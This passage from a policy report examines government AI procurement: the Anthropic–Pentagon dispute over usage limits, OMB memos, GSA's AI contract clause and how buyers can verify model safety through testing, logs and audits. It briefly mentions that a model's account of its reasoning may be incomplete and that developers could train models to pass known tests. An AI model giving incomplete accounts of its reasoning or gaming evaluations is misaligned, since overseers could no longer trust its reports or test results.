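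Anthropic's limits were a weaker safeguard than one might infer from the dispute over them. The company could not see how the military used Claude, so it relied on officials to obey the contract and on someone to reveal any violation. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The limits would mainly have restrained officials who take contracts seriously. They would also have given an official who objected to a program a contract to cite.

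Limits set by a supplier are also fragile because the supplier can change them. OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its terms about two years before it signed the classified agreement, and Google dropped a similar pledge on weapons and surveillance a year after OpenAI's change. Legislation would protect people more reliably and would bind every developer and the department.

### Buying power and the power to punish

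Anthropic's position on the classified networks gave it some leverage. The department accepted the two limits for two years, offered compromise language in the final week and kept using Claude for months after banning it. But the department had more leverage because rivals were willing to supply it, as the bargaining model predicts. Hegseth pointed to them at the February meeting, and OpenAI signed on the day his deadline expired.

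Competition therefore helped the Pentagon get rid of a usage restriction. If no other developer had offered a comparable model, the department would have had to accept the limits, do without such a model, or try to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. Someone who values the limits could conclude that fewer suppliers would have been safer, but the same competition would help a department that wanted stricter testing.

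The department never obtained Claude without the limits. It bought other companies' models instead, on terms that are only partly public. Ordinary buying power lets a customer switch suppliers, but not force a particular supplier to agree to its terms.

The designation and the boycott relied on a different kind of power. Lin distinguished between the government acting as a customer and acting as a sovereign. Courts give the government more freedom to end a contract with a critic when it acts as a customer, but an order that forbids third parties to deal with a company regulates the market. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the boycott. As the law blog Notice & Comment points out, the government could have ended its own relationship with Anthropic by ordinary means, and Amodei had offered to help.

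The two kinds of power also differ in size. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion, the low end of that estimate, would be about 13 times the revenue it expected from defense work. The company refused two days after Hegseth described most of the penalty to Amodei, so even this much larger threat did not change its position.

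The threat may have more effect on other suppliers. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller developer that sells mostly to the government might not survive a designation, so it could decide never to ask for a limit. This caution would not show up in lawsuits, and would show up in contracts only if the department released them unredacted.

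## Safety terms in government AI contracts, and whether buyers can check them

The Pentagon's terms with frontier developers are largely secret, but the rules for civilian purchases are public and have changed several times since 2024. For a few months in 2026, the government proposed removing suppliers' limits on civilian use, as the Pentagon had demanded for military use.

### Federal purchasing rules since 2024

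The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In a 2024 memo on buying AI, OMB told agencies to involve officials from different fields, keep the market competitive, and manage the risks of AI that affects people's rights or safety.

The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 but kept its emphasis on competition. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Vought (2025) tells agencies to avoid costly dependence on one supplier and, where feasible, to test products in conditions close to real use before buying. Contracts must forbid suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. The new memo also makes it policy to buy American AI where the law allows.

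A companion memo requires agencies to pause or stop using "high-impact" AI that lacks minimum safeguards, National Law Review reports. This category includes AI that is the main basis for decisions about someone's benefits, rights or safety. An agency that can't get the information it needs from a supplier may therefore have to stop using the product, so it has good reason to ask for that information before buying.

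A third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed in December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires language models to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

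Agencies must ask every supplier for four things:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes such things as training, known risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way to report answers that break the two principles

Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency can also ask about hidden instructions, content filters, tests for political bias and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. These extra questions should focus on truthfulness and neutrality, so an agency would need another basis for asking whether a model helps people write malware. Vought also concedes that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to share information.

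In May 2026, the Department of Energy made the December memo mandatory for its own contracts, including those of its nuclear weapons agency (DOE 2026). The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### GSA's contract clause

In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard clause for AI bought through its contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) would have let agencies use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", much like the clause Hegseth had ordered for the military. It would also have barred the AI from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, so the clause was probably aimed mainly at usage policies and added filters rather than refusals learned in training.

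The same draft contained several useful safety terms. Suppliers would have had to report security incidents within 72 hours. If they identified a change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails, they would have had to tell the government within seven days. They would also have had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. The government could have run its own automated tests at any time.

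Civil-society groups objected most strongly to the terms on use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed joint comments with three other nonprofits. EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) argues that "lawful" is a weak limit when the government interprets surveillance law loosely, and that the terms would require companies to disable safeguards they consider necessary.

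Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* describes different complaints from suppliers, who criticized the draft's broad scope and its ban on foreign AI. The ban covered even components made by non-US entities, so it could have excluded many products that contain foreign open-source software.

In June, GSA published a revised draft that no longer barred refusals based on a supplier's policies, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that agencies could use the model only for the work defined in each contract, and that suppliers would not have to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets. A preference for American models replaced the ban on foreign ones.

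In just over three months, GSA dropped a demand much like the one the Pentagon had enforced against Anthropic. One likely reason is that GSA proposed its terms publicly and to every supplier at once, so companies and civil-society groups could all object, whereas Anthropic negotiated alone. The civilian agencies also had less at stake, since few of them would need a model for surveillance or weapons.

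GSA issued the final clause in late September, after receiving more than 75 further comments. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that officials could use it immediately and had to use it from October 19. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes the rulemaking.

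The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to train and configure a model to give accurate, objective answers. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and critics worry about what officials will count as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which joined EFF's comments, told Will (*'Hallelujah'*, 2026) that an official could still try to coerce a supplier, although the shorter text leaves less room for this. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the June draft.

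Neither Will nor Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) mentions any return of the ban on refusals. A supplier can therefore probably keep its usage restrictions in a civilian contract unless they conflict with the clause, which overrides the supplier's standard terms.

### European and Californian terms

Public buyers in the European Union can use model contract clauses written by a network of procurement specialists that the European Commission supports. The network updated the clauses in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow human oversight. It also covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and gives the buyer a right to audit. A lighter version is available for other systems.

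The clauses are voluntary, and a buyer has to attach them to a contract that settles matters such as price and liability. Like GSA's clause, they require records, but they give more attention to how the supplier develops the system. They suit a system with one defined purpose, such as sorting benefit claims, better than a general-purpose chatbot, whose risks depend on what employees ask it to do.

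California's rules, which grew out of a 2023 executive order by Governor Gavin Newsom, focus on the buying agency. Guidelines issued in March 2024 distinguish between deliberately buying generative AI and receiving it as part of another product. Suppliers must disclose generative AI in what they offer, and officials must assess its risks before they buy. Disclosure would have helped GSA when its building-maintenance software arrived with a chatbot. But an agency learns from disclosure only that AI is present, and still has to decide what to test.

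### Which terms are about safety

| Requirement | Where it appears | Kind of safety property | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty | December 2025 memo, final GSA clause | Tested behavior | More safety |
| Politically neutral answers | December 2025 memo, GSA drafts | Tested behavior | Political |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | March draft, final GSA clause | Developer practice | More safety |
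| Security incident reports | March draft | Developer practice | More safety |
| Lifelong risk management | EU model clauses | Developer practice | More safety |
| No training on agency data | April 2025 memo, GSA drafts | Developer practice | Confidentiality |
| Any lawful use, no refusals under supplier policies | March draft | Limits on use | Removes suppliers' limits |
| Portable data and open formats | April 2025 memo, March draft | None | Competition |
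| Preference for American AI | April 2025 memo, June draft | None | Industrial policy and national security |

Some requirements fall into more than one category. A model that invents facts to please a political faction is both biased and unreliable, so a test for neutrality may also catch some factual errors.

The clearest financial penalty in GSA's drafts was for violating political neutrality. If an agency terminated a contract because the supplier had broken the "unbiased" principles, the supplier would owe the costs of shutting the system down. Neither draft set a similar charge for failing to report weaker guardrails. The March draft let the government test for safety but set no passing score, so a supplier could not know in advance what would count as failure.

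### What a buyer can verify

Testing before the award is the simplest check on a model's behavior, and the April 2025 memo recommends it. The test has to be large enough to find rare failures. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model fails on one in 1,000 requests, an agency needs to run about 3,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. An agency that sends the model 100,000 requests a day would encounter about 100 failures a day. Automation makes it practical to run thousands of tests, but they can only catch failures that a program or reviewer can recognize and that occur under the tested conditions.

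A test also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. GSA's clause gives agencies access to a new version before the supplier withdraws the old one, and the right to run their own tests. In the March draft, the government could keep its test questions secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. The right to test is probably the clause's strongest safety term, because it does not depend on the supplier's honesty. But it does little for an agency that has no tests of its own, and 30 days may be too short to develop them.

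Developer practices are harder to check. The December memo relies mainly on documents the developer writes, which can omit important facts. Microsoft's security plan for the Defense Department, for example, did not mention the company's engineers in China. An audit right like the one in the EU clauses would let the buyer compare such documents with actual practice. The Navy goes further in its SUBSAFE program by keeping its own staff at the shipyard. GSA's March draft let agencies ask for any information they needed to monitor a system, but it gave them no right to inspect a developer's premises. The June revision denied agencies access to weights and source code.

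Incident reports may miss harm caused by an AI system's answers. The March draft used the definition of an incident in federal information security law, which mainly covers threats to data and computer systems. That definition would cover a stolen password but probably not a chatbot that gave hundreds of veterans wrong medical advice. The final clause also requires a supplier to report its own material violations within 72 hours, according to Wiley, but this depends on the supplier noticing the violations and being willing to admit them.

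Logs can help an agency find incidents that a supplier misses. The March draft required AI systems to summarize the steps between a request and an answer, with links to any sources. A reviewer could then see, for example, that a wrong answer about pensions came from an outdated web page. The summary is less reliable evidence of why the model chose one answer over another, because the model's account of its reasoning may be incomplete.

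The draft also barred the supplier's staff from looking at government data, except to run the service or respond to incidents. This protects confidential information but makes it harder for a supplier to notice misuse. If an official used a model to track political opponents, for example, the supplier might never see the requests, just as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude.

Specialized public institutes could do the tests that an ordinary agency can't. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before and after release. Those agreements are voluntary and separate from purchasing. GSA's March draft gave testing rights to the government in general, without naming an institute. An agency could require an institute to evaluate each new version before adopting it, which would also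 spare dozens of agencies from building the same tests.

These checks apply least to national security systems, where mistakes could be most serious. Both of Vought's memos exempt those systems, and the public can't see the oversight section of OpenAI's classified agreement with the Pentagon.

### Purchases without a negotiated contract

Even a well-written safety clause has no effect if the purchase doesn't include it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that the cities acquired many AI tools without a competitive solicitation or a negotiated contract.

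One reason AI purchases can escape review is their low price. Cities let employees buy products below a price threshold with a government payment card, assuming that small purchases carry little risk. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Free tools and donations can also escape review, and the city then accepts the supplier's terms of use unchanged. An IT director said that in his city, a department could buy products below the threshold without anyone outside it knowing. An employee there had used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information.

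Cities also "piggyback" on existing contracts through cooperative purchasing, often without adding terms of their own. Several had adopted AI clauses from a coalition of local governments, including requirements to report incidents and allow audits, but these clauses did not apply to purchases made through either shortcut.

Cities often had to sign formal contracts before they could try a product. After harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One contract allowed the city only five support calls. When buying a chatbot, one city never discussed the risk of false answers with the supplier.

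Three of the seven cities responded by creating a separate AI review outside the purchasing process that can also cover free tools. This seems better than lowering the price threshold, since running a full competition for every $20 subscription would cost more than the software. Johnson and colleagues found most of their participants through personal contacts, and large cities are overrepresented, so the study shows how cities can acquire AI without the contract terms applying but can't estimate the share of purchases where this happens.

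Piggybacking can help agencies that buy through the federal schedule. GSA planned to add its clause to the schedule in an update due on November 6, 2026. Once a supplier's schedule contract contains the clause, an agency that places a $1 order gets the same protections as one that spends millions. The clause might still not cover tools that employees use for free or contracts that agencies sign outside GSA.

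### Whether purchasing rules change products for everyone

A purchasing rule would matter far more if developers applied it to the models they sell to everyone. The best evidence that a rule can spread this way comes from construction. Simcoe and Toffel's *Government green procurement spillovers* (2014) compares California cities that required their new public buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly construction, with similar cities that had no such rule, before and after its adoption. It uses instrumental variables to address the possibility that greener cities would have built greener buildings anyway.

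Private developers in cities with a rule adopted the standard more often, although the rule did not apply to them. Local building professionals also invested in the expertise needed to meet the standard. This suggests that public projects gave architects and contractors a reason to learn the standard, which then made it easier for them to offer it to private clients.

AI resembles this case in that once a developer has built a better test or safeguard for the government, extending it to other customers may cost little. Similarly, Microsoft made security logs free for all its customers in 2023, partly because of pressure from federal officials.

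Other features of the AI market make such spillovers less likely. LEED gave every city and builder the same public standard and an independent certifier, while GSA's clause lets each agency choose its own tests and keep them secret. Frontier developers already employ the relevant experts, so they have less to learn from government work than a local architect does. They can also satisfy a government rule with special instructions or a separate model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, without changing the commercial product. Government sales are also a small part of Anthropic's revenue.

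Spillovers may come more easily through contracts than through models. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for business readers, recommends that private buyers copy GSA's combination of advance notice, access to the next model and buyer-run tests. The post isn't evidence that companies have done so, but if they did, developers would face the same demand from customers who provide most of their revenue.

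Researchers could look for this effect after the clause has been in force for a year. They could check whether developers notify all customers or only federal customers about weaker guardrails, and whether developers that sell to the government changed their practices more than those that don't. Terms about portability and advance access are the best ones to study because they are easy to observe from outside.

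### Contracts as a substitute for legislation

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who warned about the $1 offers, considers contracts a poor way to govern military AI. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026, on the legal website Lawfare), she argues that contracts lack the public debate and permanence of a statute and bind only the parties that sign them.

Enforcement is also slow. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken a limit on use must usually keep working and seek compensation later. Under an "other transaction" agreement, that process exists only if the two sides wrote it into the deal. A supplier can withdraw its product if the contract allows it, but by then the forbidden use has happened. When a developer sells through an integrator, its limits may be in a separate commercial agreement between the two companies.

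Tillipman sees more promise in technical controls, which can block a use before it happens. OpenAI says it keeps its Pentagon models in the cloud and runs classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden requests. It is unclear what would happen if the classifiers blocked a use the contract allows as lawful.

Her criticism applies mainly to contracts that restrain the government. An agency that wants to restrain a supplier has more leverage because it can suspend use at once under GSA's clause and withhold payment for failures the contract clearly defines. Contracts are therefore better suited to requiring tests and incident reports than to preventing surveillance by the agency that signs them.

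The main argument for contracts is speed. GSA went from a first draft to a binding clause in under eight months, including two rounds of public comment, while the bill to protect competition in defense AI lapsed without a vote. A contract can also specify a test for one task, which would be too detailed for a statute, and officials can revise it when the technology changes.

Officials can adopt and withdraw purchasing rules quickly. OMB's 2024 memo lasted less than a year, and a later GSA administrator could withdraw the new clause without congressional approval. Terms in signed contracts last longer, but only until the contract ends or the parties amend it. One compromise would be a short statute that requires independent testing and incident reporting for all government AI and lets contracts specify the tests. Meanwhile, agencies could use their contracts to find out which requirements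 work.

### Compliance costs and smaller suppliers

Paperwork usually costs a small supplier more in proportion to its sales. If a company had to spend $1 million on documentation, lawyers and testing tools, that would be 0.2 percent of the $500 million in public-sector revenue that Anthropic expected in 2026, but half the government sales of a startup that sells $2 million to government. The largest developers also already publish model cards and usage policies, so they can meet many of the December memo's requirements with existing documents.

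In August, the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, told GSA that the June draft's duties for subcontractors were unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC 2026). Such a developer may have no contract with the firm that sells its model to the government, and no reason to sign one.

GSA reduced this burden in the final clause. Only subcontractors that handle government data now have to accept its terms, a change Nvidia had argued for. Main contractors also don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as the weights. Models with only public weights don't get this exemption, and most leading open-weight developers keep their training data private, so the clause still favors closed American models over much of the competition that could lower their prices.

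The largest developers did not get everything they wanted, and some requirements help their smaller competitors. Open data formats make it easier for an agency to switch to a smaller supplier, and government-run tests save a startup from having to prove its quality in other ways. But a rule that requires 30 days of access to two versions of a model is harder for a small company to meet, because it may not have the computing capacity to run both.

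GSA also set a cap of 25 percent of the affected order on what a supplier owes for shutting down its system after a termination for cause. The cap is 25 cents on a $1 promotional order and $100,000 on a $400,000 order, an amount that might worry a small firm but not a frontier developer.
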